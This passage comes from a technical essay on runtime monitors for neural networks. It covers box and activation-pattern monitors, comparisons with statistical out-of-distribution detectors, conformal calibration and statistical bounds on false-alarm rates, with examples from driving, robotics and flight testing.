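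They repeated this with different numbers of known classes on four data sets: the digits, pictures of clothing, the traffic signs, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They counted a warning as false if the prediction was correct, and counted a miss whenever the monitor accepted a wrong prediction, whether the image belonged to a known or an unknown class. This definition makes errors far more common than in the 2018 tests, where every image belonged to a class the network had learned.

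Henzinger and colleagues present their detection and false-warning rates as bar charts without printed values. They compared their clustered boxes with confidence thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, and on the digits and clothing also with the 2018 pattern monitor. They report that the confidence thresholds did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. On the digits, their monitor was also faster than the pattern monitor, taking 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images on four layers, compared with 48 and 17 seconds for the pattern monitor on one layer.

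They also simulated the converged boxes described earlier by adding the test images of the known classes to the record. The false warnings disappeared, but the soundness guarantee ensures this when the monitor checks images from its own record, so it is no evidence about new images. Detection of foreign images barely changed, which is more informative because it means the boxes could grow to cover thousands of additional familiar images without taking in many foreign ones.

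The traffic signs were harder because there were fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which left the boxes too small to cover ordinary new signs. Henzinger and colleagues therefore used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%. In a digit test with five known and five foreign classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false warnings. They picked this value from the same test results, so a new set of digits might need a different one.

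Watching more layers, by contrast, can add warnings but never remove them, because the monitor accepts an image only if every watched layer accepts it. In the digit tests, most of the added warnings were correct. The additional layers helped mainly when the network had been trained on only a few of the digits. When it had been trained on many, the last layer alone was precise enough.

### Why several boxes beat one

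Images of one class often produce separate groups of responses, and a single box around them also covers the space between. Suppose two neurons have values near (1, 9) for cars seen from the front and near (9, 1) for cars seen from behind, with each value within 0.5 of these centers. One box for all cars runs from 0.5 to 9.5 in both directions and has an area of 81, while two boxes, one per group, have a combined area of 2. Both monitors are sound, but if a scooter produces (5, 5), only the single box accepts it.

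Cheng and colleagues use a similar picture in their 2023 tutorial to explain why later monitors don't use a single box. They point out that a union of boxes, like a set of binary patterns, can match a recorded region that has gaps.

The number of boxes therefore affects the trade-off between alarms and misses in the same way as γ. With one box for every recorded image, the monitor would reject almost every new image. Yahiaoui and colleagues varied the number of boxes while keeping the rest of their detector fixed. On CIFAR-10, which has about 5,000 training images per class, more boxes improved the separation of familiar from foreign images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and fewer images in each, more boxes slightly worsened the separation when the foreign images resembled the familiar ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the highest and lowest values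 in a small cluster depend on a few images.

The way the images are grouped also affects the results. Their best results came from merging two groups only if even the most distant members were close, which produces compact clusters. Merging groups as soon as any two members were close produced long, thin clusters, and adding more boxes then made almost no difference. The k-means method that Henzinger and colleagues had used did worse than the method that produces compact clusters.

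Replacing boxes with other shapes has helped less than one might expect. Henzinger and colleagues tried balls, which were too coarse because a ball has the same radius for every neuron, though the neurons' ranges differ widely. They also tried octagons, which are boxes with diagonal cuts across their corners. Boxes on four layers detected more foreign digits than octagons on one layer, gave fewer false warnings, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The comparison favors the boxes because they covered three more layers, but it suggests that monitoring a second layer is a better use of computing time than using a tighter shape.

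### Comparisons with statistical detectors

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the foreign-class experiment on the same four data sets to compare boxes with their own Gaussian monitor, which counts how many neurons fall within their usual range. They adjusted the Gaussian monitor until its false-alarm rate was similar to that of the boxes, then compared how many foreign images each caught. The Gaussian monitor mostly caught a similar number or more, and clearly more on CIFAR-10.

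Performance varied widely with the data and the number of known classes. In Hashemi and colleagues' plots, which cover both monitors, detection rates range from roughly 65% to 95% on the digits and from roughly 10% to 90% on CIFAR-10. They call the occasional low detection and high false-alarm rates a problem for industrial use.

The paper gives exact values only for the Gaussian monitor on digits. The monitor caught 73.5% of foreign digits with a false-alarm rate of 6.4% when watching the last of four layers, and 80.0% with a rate of 9.8% when watching all four. The false-alarm rate is ambiguous because the paper defines it as the share of warnings that are false but also calls it the type-1 error, which normally means the share of familiar inputs that trigger a warning. These two shares can differ greatly. For example, if a monitor receives 10,000 familiar and 10 foreign images, warns about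 6.4% of the familiar ones and catches 7 of the foreign ones, about 99% of its warnings are false.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) later tested 19 detectors on a digit network against more kinds of foreign data. It scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability, as a percentage, that the detector ranks a randomly chosen foreign image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response lies from the average while allowing for correlations between neurons, scored 100 on digits with inverted colors and 98 on Japanese characters, but only 62 on digits with added noise. Another detector, GradNorm, had the best score on noise, 89, but scored 0 on inverted digits.

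A score of 0 means that the detector ranked every inverted digit as more familiar than every normal one, so reversing its output would make it perfect. Several detectors in the comparison have scores of this kind, including the Gaussian monitor, which two of the *Monitizer* researchers had helped to design. The software may have reversed some of the scores, so the exact ranking is less reliable than the general finding that a detector's performance depends heavily on the kind of foreign data.

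Azeem and colleagues include Henzinger's box monitor in their software but leave it out of this comparison because it has no threshold to vary. An AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds, whereas a monitor that only accepts or rejects has a single operating point. This is one reason sound monitors in their original form seldom appear in statistical benchmarks.

In 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues removed the obstacle by using the boxes to compute a score, the number of monitored values outside the best-fitting box. They used OpenOOD, a public benchmark that applies every detector to the same trained networks. In this benchmark, a detector makes an error when it mistakes a familiar image for a foreign one or the reverse, whether or not the network's answer was right. "Far" foreign images differ plainly from the familiar ones, such as house numbers shown to a network trained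 on CIFAR-10. "Near" foreign images are similar photographs from different classes. ImageNet-1K is a much larger collection than CIFAR-10, with a thousand classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, far | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, predicted class only | 94.47 | 90.67 | 91.83 | 75.54 |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 94.50 | 90.74 | 95.11 | 78.60 |
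| Distance to nearest training examples | 92.96 | 90.64 | 90.18 | 71.10 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.72 | 84.20 | 74.25 | 55.44 |
| Network's own confidence | 90.73 | 88.03 | 85.23 | 76.02 |
| SCALE (rescales the network's activations) | 86.39 | 84.84 | 96.53 | 81.36 |

*AUROC in percent, from Yahiaoui and colleagues; their boxes count values outside the limits.*

The boxes are competitive with detectors that make statistical assumptions. They come first on CIFAR-10, though by a negligible margin on near images. On ImageNet-1K, the averaged boxes come second to SCALE on near images and third on far ones, where ASH, another method that modifies the network's activations, scored 95.74. On two networks with the newer transformer design, the averaged boxes scored 82.33 and 83.02 on near images, against 80.09 and 78.97 for the best alternatives. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their own method,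 so these results need independent confirmation. They are still a better guide to what boxes can do than the scores from 2018 to 2021, which came from small networks and mostly from very easy images.

A monitor can have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms. The benchmark also measures how many familiar images trigger a warning at the threshold that catches 95% of the foreign ones. On CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate for the boxes was 20% with far images and 34% with near ones. With near images on ImageNet-1K, it was 60% for SCALE, the best detector in the comparison, and 66% for the averaged boxes. Cheng considered 1% too high for automated driving. A more lenient threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more than 5% of the foreign images.

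Averaging helps a lot on ImageNet, but it can also make the monitor warn about recorded images, which the benchmark doesn't measure. A recorded image always scores zero if the monitor checks only the predicted class, but the averaged version computes a score for every class and weights it by the probability that the network assigns to that class. Suppose the network gives a recorded picture of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The picture lies inside a cat box, but 20 of its values are outside the nearest dog box, so its averaged score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8. With any threshold below 8, the monitor would warn about this picture. Engineers can restore the guarantee that recorded images never trigger a warning by setting the threshold at the highest recorded score, but the monitor might then catch far fewer foreign images.

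There is less recent evidence for binary patterns. According to the 2023 tutorial, a monitor of this kind achieves state-of-the-art results among detectors of foreign images. That monitor takes its patterns from convolutional layers, which scan an image for local features, and counts a neuron as on if its value exceeds a chosen percentile instead of zero. It differs considerably from the 2018 design, so its results are little evidence of how well the original would perform today.

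### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong decisions?

The tests so far count different things as errors, and researchers disagree about which of them a monitor should catch. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong decisions, and that unfamiliarity matters only as a sign of them. If so, even a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs would fall short, because it would reject unfamiliar images that the network classifies correctly and accept familiar images that the network gets wrong.

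To test how much this matters, they simulated a perfect detector, using their knowledge of which data set each image came from. They paired each of three familiar data sets with nine kinds of foreign data and used two networks, giving 54 scenarios. The foreign data included new classes, images that were blurred, brightened or pixelated, and images altered by an attacker. With new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios. The errors it missed were ordinary mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many correct decisions.

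Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including a box monitor, under both definitions, and the rankings differed. The box monitor caught the largest share of wrong decisions, but not the largest share of foreign images. The comparison favored the other five monitors, because the researchers gave them the thresholds that worked best in hindsight, while the box monitor had no threshold to adjust.

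A simple version with one box per class caught on average 75% of the errors, and 68% of its warnings were right. When the researchers left misclassified training images out of the record, it caught 77%, and about 68% of its warnings were still right. One of their networks had misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but such images tend to be outliers, which stretch the boxes.

The 68% can't be compared directly with the 32% of the 2018 digit monitor, because they come from very different mixtures of images. Suppose a monitor catches 77% of errors and also warns on 36% of correct decisions. If half of all decisions are wrong, 68% of its warnings are right, but if only 1.19% are wrong, as in the digit test, about 2.5% of its warnings are right. Guérin and colleagues' scenarios contain whole data sets of foreign images, so errors are far more common in them than would be acceptable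 in a working system.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* takes the same position, defining a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the images come from. The tool *Prophecy* (2025) takes this approach, using decision trees trained on neuron activations to label each new output as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

Researchers who look for unfamiliar inputs consider a warning about one justified even when the network classifies it correctly. Azeem and colleagues hold that the network's answer to an unfamiliar input is unreliable, even when its confidence is high. On this view, a correct answer may be luck. Hashemi and colleagues likewise write that the only responsible answer to such an input is "don't know". Henzinger and colleagues treat detecting ordinary misclassifications as a separate, complementary task.

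Guérin and colleagues have the stronger case when a warning makes the system discard the network's decision, because it is dangerous for a car to brake for no reason or to misread a sign that resembles the training data. Their definition is also easier to apply, since a label shows whether a decision was wrong, while there is no clear standard for how much brightening makes a photograph unfamiliar. But it requires labels, so it covers only situations that somebody thought to collect. It also fits badly with the other use that Cheng and colleagues had in mind in 2018, which was to tell developers that the data in operation may have drifted. A warning for that purpose doesn't require the car to stop, and it is useful even when the network classified the unfamiliar image correctly.

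### Language models and object detectors

Most of the published numbers concern networks that assign one label to one image. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies clustered boxes to language models that developers have adapted to a specialist subject by training small additional layers. The monitor records how these layers respond to the training questions and rejects a new question if the response lies outside every box. To keep it from rejecting paraphrases, the researchers enlarge the boxes in proportion to the spread of the recorded values, until a preset 95% or so of a separate set of familiar questions pass. Because the boxes only grow, the monitor never rejects a recorded question.

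Object detectors, which must find objects in an image as well as name them, pose a different difficulty. The 2023 tutorial lists four ways they fail: they overlook an object, report one that isn't there, give it the wrong class, or get its size wrong. In 2018 Cheng and colleagues expected their method to transfer directly to detectors such as YOLO, which divides an image into a grid and predicts objects for each cell. This is plausible for a reported object, because the monitor can look up the response in the record for the reported class.

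An overlooked pedestrian is harder to catch, because the network reports no object whose class the monitor could look up. The monitor would need a record of the responses that cells produce when they are empty, and empty cells can contain road, sky, walls or trees. A set large enough to cover the responses to all of these might easily cover the response to the overlooked pedestrian too. The tutorial describes an alternative that records where objects of each size appeared in the training images, instead of recording neuron responses. It warns when a detected object has a location or size outside this record, and it compares successive frames to notice when an object disappears. It would still miss a pedestrian whom the network never detected in any frame.

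## What can statistics promise about alarms on future inputs?

A sample of ordinary inputs can provide a bound on how often a monitor will warn about further ordinary inputs, provided both come from the same source. The results below assume that every input, recorded or new, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Many need only exchangeability, a weaker condition under which every ordering of the inputs is equally likely. Conditions in operation may violate both assumptions, but some assumption linking past and future inputs is necessary, because without one a sample gives no information about the next input.

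### What ε and δ cover

The earlier monitor gives no warnings on 1,000 held-out images. If its true warning rate were above 0.46%, the probability of this result would be below 0.9954¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. An engineer can therefore state with at least 99% confidence that the rate is at most 0.46%.

Statistical guarantees often bound the error by ε with confidence at least 1 − δ. Here ε = 0.0046 limits the share of future inputs that will trigger a warning, and δ = 0.01 limits the probability that the engineer drew an unrepresentative sample. If the sample is unrepresentative, the true warning rate may be well above ε. *Bounding the Fat Shattering Dimension of a Composition Function Class* (2011) explains that δ is needed because no sample is large enough to rule out a bad draw. Learning theorists call such guarantees "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately"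 to ε.

For a finished monitor that raises no alarm on n held-out images, the statement holds if n is at least ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = δ = 0.01, about 460 images are enough. Halving ε doubles this number, as does lowering δ from 1% to 0.01%, so reducing δ takes far fewer extra images than reducing ε by the same factor.

Such a statement is still possible when the monitor gives a few warnings. On the reconstructed counts, the 2018 digit monitor with γ = 2 gave warnings for 60 of 10,000 validation images, or 0.6%. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on its true warning rate is about 0.8%, assuming the engineers fixed γ before looking at the images. If they compared three values of γ on the same images, they should divide δ by three, which raises the limit only slightly.

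### One neuron, then forty

A min–max box comes with a limit on its alarm rate even before anyone tests it on further images.

If we add a new input's value to the n recorded values for one neuron, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the newest under exchangeability. The new value lies above the recorded range only if it is the single largest of the n + 1, which has a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). The same bound applies to falling below the range. The new value therefore falls outside the range with a probability of at most 2/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. This bound is 20% with 9 recorded values and 0.02% with 9,999.

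This is a special case of the rule that a new value has a probability of at least k/(n + 1) of being no larger than the k-th smallest of n earlier values. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to calibrate a warning system for test pilots.

An input leaves a 40-neuron box if at least one neuron leaves its range. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on one another. With 9,999 recorded inputs, the alarm rate is therefore at most 40 × 0.02% = 0.8%, or 2d/(n + 1) for d neurons and n recorded inputs. If the monitor records values after the ReLU function and every neuron output zero for at least one recorded input, the lower limits are all zero. No new value can fall below them, so the bound drops to 0.4%.

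The same box is now guaranteed to accept all 9,999 recorded inputs and to have at most a 0.8% probability of rejecting a new ordinary input.

Because these monitors keep a separate box for each class, n counts only the images of one class. With 999 images, the bound for 40 neurons is 8%, which is consistent with the trouble Henzinger and colleagues had with small traffic-sign classes. Splitting a class into several groups also raises the bound. If a rule fixed in advance sorts the images into k groups, each with its own box, the bound becomes 2dk/(n + 1). For ten boxes built from 9,999 images, that is 8%, compared with 0.8% for a single box. Clustering forms the groups from the images themselves, so even this weaker bound does not directly apply.

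### A guarantee for one particular box

The 0.8% is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. An unlucky sample with few extreme values gives a box that is too small, so its alarm rate can exceed 0.8%. For a guarantee about the box they actually have, the engineers need the form with ε and δ.

Learning theory has a standard exercise for this. In the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a learner sees points in a plane, labeled as inside or outside an unknown rectangle, and answers with the tightest rectangle around the inside points. The proof places a strip along each of the four sides. A box monitor has 2d sides and no outside points, but the same steps work:

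1. For each side, mark a strip that contains the most extreme values of that neuron and has a probability of ε/(2d).
2. If at least one recorded input falls in the strip, the box reaches into it. A new input can then leave the box on that side only through the rest of the strip, so the probability is at most ε/(2d).
3. If this is true of all 2d strips, the total alarm rate is at most 2d × ε/(2d) = ε.
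4. The probability that all n recorded inputs miss a given strip is (1 − ε/(2d))ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/(2d)).
5. The probability that they miss at least one of the strips is therefore at most 2d × e^(−nε/(2d)). This is no more than δ if n ≥ (2d/ε) × ln(2d/δ).

For d = 40 and ε = δ = 0.01, this gives 8,000 × ln(8,000), or about 72,000 samples. Each class would need that many, which is more than the whole digit training set contains.

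The number of samples actually needed is much lower. The closure algorithm chooses the smallest set of a given kind that contains the data, and *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that it always achieves the best possible error bound up to a constant factor. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) gives the matching sample size, which grows like (1/ε) × (D + ln(1/δ)). D measures how flexible the kind of set is, and for boxes it equals the number of sides, 2d. Unlike the bound from the strip argument, this formula does not multiply the number of sides by a logarithm.

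These results leave the constant open, but a more careful count is possible for boxes. For a single neuron, n recorded values divide the distribution into n + 1 shares of equal average size, and the range of recorded values excludes the two outermost shares. When no two values are equal, the probability that these two shares total more than ε equals the probability that at most one of n draws lands in a region of probability ε. For ε = 0.01, 662 values bring this probability below 1%, whereas the strip formula requires 1,060.

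The method extends to 40 neurons if we cut off the 80 sides one at a time and set aside the input that determines each cut. The box fails only if at most 79 of the n draws land in the region. About 10,200 samples are then enough, a seventh of what the strip argument requires.

In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) apply the same idea to a network's outputs. They sample random inputs, fit a set that contains every sampled output, and show that with enough samples the set will contain a new output with probability at least 1 − ε. They reserve "with probability one" for sets that cover every output the network can produce. Their method is explicitly statistical, although its set encloses the whole sample, as a sound monitor's does.

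### Patterns that occur only once

Engineers cannot calculate a comparable bound in advance for a set of stored patterns, because it has no sides to count. If every image produces a unique pattern, a monitor with γ = 0 will warn about every new image, however many it has recorded.

The missing mass is the probability that the next image's pattern is absent from the record. Its Good–Turing estimate, computed from the sample itself, is the share of images whose pattern occurs exactly once.

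The reason is again exchangeability. Among n + 1 images, the last one has an unseen pattern exactly when no other image shares it. Each image is equally likely to be the last, so the probability of an unseen pattern equals the expected share of images whose pattern appears only once. Engineers have to estimate this share from only n images, which on average inflates the estimate by at most 1/n.

Suppose ten images produce these patterns in a layer of six neurons:

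| Pattern | Number of images | Distance to the closest other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 001011 | 4 | 1 |
| 001111 | 3 | 1 |
| 101011 | 1 | 1 |
| 001001 | 1 | 1 |
| 110100 | 1 | 5 |

Three of the ten images have a pattern that appears only once in the record, so the estimated probability that the next image will have an unseen pattern is 30%. The estimate doesn't use the fact that 59 of the 64 possible patterns are missing from the record, because most of them may never occur.

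The method also works for enlarged sets if engineers count the images that have no other image's pattern within distance γ. For γ = 1, only the image with pattern 110100 qualifies, so the estimate falls to 10%. Ten images are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a real record has thousands, and counting them takes little effort.

Cheng and colleagues did not report how many of their recorded patterns occurred only once. If the training images were interchangeable with new ones, the share of training images whose pattern occurred only once should roughly match the share of correctly classified validation images whose pattern was unseen.

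### Why the training images do not qualify

All the results above treat recorded and new inputs as interchangeable, but there is good reason to expect a mismatch, because training has adjusted the network's weights to fit the training images. The traffic-sign network of 2018 classified 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 96.73% of its validation images. If the two sets were interchangeable, these figures would differ only by chance.

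The responses inside the network probably differ as well. A network tends to separate its training images more cleanly than new ones, so the responses to training images may fill a smaller region. A box around that region would then be too small, and the monitor would warn more often than the bound allows. At γ = 0, the stop-sign monitor found an unseen pattern in 32.92% of validation images. Having few training images could also explain this, but either way the training data poorly represented the patterns that ordinary new signs would produce.

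The bounds of 0.8% for 9,999 inputs and 1% for 72,000 therefore do not apply to monitors built from training data, such as Cheng's and Henzinger's. The sure guarantee is unaffected because it does not cover new inputs.

Held-out data restore the statistical guarantee. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives the general condition that the rule that scores the inputs must stay fixed once fitted and must not adapt to calibration or test data. A box built from m held-out images meets this condition, and its alarm rate is at most 2d/(m + 1) on average.

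Designers can still use the training images by starting with a box around the training responses and stretching it until it also contains the held-out ones. The monitor then never warns about an image from either set. The bound still holds, since a larger box can only warn less often, but m counts only the held-out images. The larger box will also miss more foreign inputs.

When there are few images, setting some aside leaves little data for fitting the detector. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a compromise: engineers divide the data into, say, ten parts and fit the detector ten times, each time leaving out one part and scoring it. This makes better use of the data, but its guarantee is weaker than that of a clean split. If the monitor reads the network's neurons, each fit also includes training the network.

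### Conformal anomaly detection

Held-out data can calibrate any measure of strangeness. Conformal anomaly detection does this in five steps, as Hennhöfer and colleagues set them out:

1. Split the ordinary data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit a scoring rule on the training set alone. Higher scores mean stranger inputs.
3. Score the n calibration inputs.
4. For a new input, count the calibration scores that are at least as high as its own, add one, and divide by n + 1. The result is its p-value.
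5. Warn if the p-value is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the engineers are willing to accept.

Suppose there are 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.05. If three of them score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 4/100 and the monitor warns, but if five do, the p-value is 6/100 and it does not. An in-domain input is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any scoring rule, though a monitor with a poor rule detects little.

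The 2018 monitor fits this scheme well if the score is the Hamming distance between a new pattern and the closest recorded pattern for the predicted digit. In the reconstructed counts, 60 of the 10,000 validation images have a distance of three or more, and 201 have a distance of two or more. An image at distance three therefore has a p-value of 61/10,001, or 0.6%, and one at distance two has a p-value of 202/10,001, or 2.0%. With α = 1%, the monitor warns about the image at distance three and accepts the one at distance two, just as it does with γ = 2. Engineers can thus choose γ from a stated false-alarm rate, whereas Cheng and colleagues looked for a setting at which the images that triggered warnings tended to be misclassified.

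A sound threshold at the highest recorded score is the strictest setting of a conformal detector, α = 1/(n + 1), which is the smallest possible p-value.

The rate α applies to every input, so false alarms accumulate. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector that uses α = 0.001 to find attacks in sensor data. With a reading every ten seconds, it raises about one false alarm every three hours. A neural network that processes ten camera images a second with α = 0.01 would raise one every ten seconds on average.

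Operators may care more about the share of warnings that are false. For a batch of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected value of this share to a target α. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. In a demonstration on space-shuttle data with a target of 20%, Hennhöfer and colleagues found that 18% of the flagged inputs were false alarms and that the detector caught 99% of the anomalies. A monitor in a car cannot wait for a batch, and the versions that decide on each input as it arrives flag inputs less readily and catch fewer anomalies.

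### All calibration sets, or the one in hand

Like the 0.8% for the box, the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets. But an engineer deploys a monitor with one calibration set and may use it for years. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that the results may be systematically invalid for a large fraction of users, those with "unlucky" calibration data.

The difference is easy to see in recent robot monitors, which have small calibration sets. In the dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a robot's controller repeatedly plans several movements ahead, and a monitor called STAC measures how much successive plans differ for the same moments. STAC adds up these measurements over a run and warns if the total passes a threshold. Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, using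 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot that pushes a chair. Each run counts as one sample because the movements within it depend on one another.

With 50 calibration runs and α = 5%, a conformal threshold is the second-highest score, and the average false-alarm rate is 2/51, or 3.9%. The true rate for a particular calibration set may be higher. If no two scores are equal, it exceeds 5% for about 28% of possible calibration sets and 10% for about 3%. Raising the threshold to the highest score reduces the share of sets with a rate above 5% from 28% to 8%, and also makes the monitor sound for its calibration runs.

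Ten calibration runs are too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Even with the threshold at the highest calibration score, the guarantee only limits the average rate to 1/11, or about 9%, and about one calibration set in nine leaves a true rate above 20%. On the real robot, STAC gave one false alarm in ten further successful runs, but ten runs are too few to show whether its calibration set left a low or a high true rate.

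Statisticians call a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use "calibration-conditional", and it is again stated in terms of ε and δ. The software by Hennhöfer and colleagues lets the user choose δ. With δ = 0.1, it adjusts the p-values so that they are valid for that calibration set with at least 90% probability. The adjustment makes the detector more conservative, so it catches fewer anomalies.

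The guarantee also depends on which runs are used for calibration. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, monitor robots that follow everyday-language instructions, such as putting dishes in a cabinet. They calibrate a threshold that changes over the course of a run so that the probability of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run is at most α. They also test the monitor on new tasks, but the bound does not strictly cover successful runs of these tasks because those runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

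### Why the bounds cover false alarms and not misses

A calibration set of ordinary inputs contains no information about foreign ones. A monitor that ignores its input and warns at random 1% of the time satisfies a false-alarm bound of 1% but misses 99% of the inputs it should catch. It is the statistical counterpart of the sound monitor that accepts every pattern. Coverage guarantees for stored sets have the same weakness. Anderson and Sojoudi point out that a set with the required coverage can be much larger than the region where outputs fall, since including empty space does not reduce coverage.

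Detection rates therefore vary widely under the same kind of guarantee. On the real robot, STAC caught eight of ten failures. In simulated tests where the controller consistently did the wrong thing, STAC caught only 44%, because the controller's successive plans agreed with one another. Agia added a second detector, a vision-language model that analyzes video of the run. Together the two detectors caught 93% of failures, but false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, a version of STAC reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.665 on familiar tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, and guessing gives 0.5.

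Agia notes that a guarantee on detecting failures would require data from failed runs. Feldman and colleagues get such data from simulation. Their monitor is meant to warn a test pilot a quarter of a second before a maneuver becomes unsafe, which they define as a lateral acceleration of 0.5 g or more. They simulated flights with randomly varied aircraft properties until they had 50 unsafe ones, and calibrated the alarm threshold on those. The resulting guarantee limits the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning but not false alarms, the reverse of the usual guarantee. In tests with ten separately built monitors, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit.

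With 50 unsafe flights, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. More importantly, the guarantee covers only the danger the researchers simulated. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything foreign to a training set, so an activation monitor cannot have a comparable guarantee for foreign inputs in general.

Engineers can, however, collect ordinary misclassifications from labeled held-out images. The digit network's 119 errors on the validation images would be enough for a rough calibration, but the monitor misses 31% of them even at γ = 0, its strictest setting.

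A monitor can even meet its false-alarm target while a fault persists. In *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026), the monitor raises its threshold after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every quiet step. This holds the long-run alarm rate at α for any sequence of scores that keeps the threshold within bounds. Suppose the step size for these updates is 0.1 and a permanent fault raises all scores by 2. The fault causes about 2/0.1 = 20 extra alarms in total. By then the threshold has also risen by 2, and the alarm rate returns to α although the fault is still there.

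### Where "almost sure" properly applies

Almost-sure statements can describe what a monitor's record approaches as it grows indefinitely. Devroye and Wise (1980), in *Detection of Abnormal Behavior Via Nonparametric Estimation of the Support*, studied a problem close to activation monitoring. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region that contains every draw with probability one. Someone who knew the support could report any observation outside it as abnormal. In practice, we have to estimate it from independent observations, and an estimate is consistent if it approaches the true support as the number of observations increases.

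A layer has finitely many activation patterns, so if engineers could record held-out inputs forever, they would almost surely eventually record every pattern with a probability above zero. From then on, ordinary inputs would almost surely trigger no warnings. But no finite number of inputs is certain to be enough.

As data grows, a min–max box also approaches a limit, the smallest box around the support, including any gaps inside. More data can therefore eliminate false alarms on ordinary inputs, but foreign inputs in the gaps still pass. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) replaces the full support with a more modest target, a simple region that new points fall outside with a probability chosen in advance.

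Atarmla uses "almost surely" in this proper sense for the long-run alarm rate when scores rise steadily. If scores rise by 0.0001 per step, with α = 1% and a step size of 0.1, the alarm rate converges almost surely to 1% + 0.0001/0.1 = 1.1%. This is a limit over infinitely many steps, so the theorem does not determine the rate over the next hour.

By this standard, Cheng and colleagues chose the wrong term in 2018 for what statistics offers from a finite sample. The larger problem is comparing the sure guarantee with the statistical one, because the first covers inputs already recorded and the second covers future inputs. A strong guarantee about recorded inputs cannot make up for the lack of one about future inputs.

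Cheng and colleagues wrote that without distribution shift the digit monitor with γ = 2 would stay silent for 99.4% of its time in operation, and in a footnote they make a similar assumption about the share of warnings that point to errors. Both claims are statistical, so soundness does not support them. If the 10,000 validation images were a fair sample and had played no part in choosing γ, they would support a silence rate of at least 99.2%, with 99% confidence.

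## Why are probabilistic claims hard to carry into operation?

Statistical bounds on future alarms can fail if the inputs in operation differ from the sample, which is why, in 2018, Cheng and colleagues considered probabilistic claims hard to certify. Even if test and operation matched perfectly, the worst failures would be too rare for any feasible test to measure how often they occur.

### When the mix of conditions changes

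Suppose engineers test a network and its monitor on 10,000 road images, 9,500 taken by day and 500 at night. The monitor warns about 38 day images and 40 night images, and misses 76 of the network's errors by day and 30 at night. A car that uses both then goes on sale in a northern city, where half of winter driving is in the dark.

| | Day | Night | Test mix (95% day) | Winter mix (50% day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
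| Images with a warning | 0.4% | 8% | 0.78% | 4.2% |
| Images with a missed error | 0.8% | 6% | 1.06% | 3.4% |

The alarm rate rises more than fivefold and the rate of missed errors more than threefold, although the network, the monitor and the separate rates for day and night are unchanged. This is a covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same.

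Engineers who know the new mix can recalculate the totals, as in the table. But the night figures come from only 500 images. Forty warnings in 500 are consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 11%, and this uncertainty now affects half of all images instead of a twentieth.

Recalculation fails for a condition that nobody sampled. If a tenth of winter driving is in snow but the test set contains none, the overall alarm rate could be anywhere from 3.8% (no warnings in snow) to 13.8% (a warning for every snowy image). The test results cannot narrow this range, and engineers who never thought of snow will not know to calculate it.

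A guarantee that holds on average can also hide poor predictions in some conditions, even when the data has not shifted. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) describe a car at an intersection that can safely turn left or right but would break a safety rule by going straight. A monitor with such a guarantee may predict the common maneuvers well and a rare, dangerous one badly. Cairoli and colleagues therefore calibrate the monitor separately for each maneuver.

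Calibrating separately for each condition also protects against a change in the mix of conditions. If the false-alarm rate is at most 1% by day and at most 1% at night, it is at most 1% in every mixture of the two. But each condition needs its own calibration set, with at least 99 inputs for a conformal rate of 1%, and night inputs in operation must still resemble those in the calibration set.

### Reweighting the calibration data

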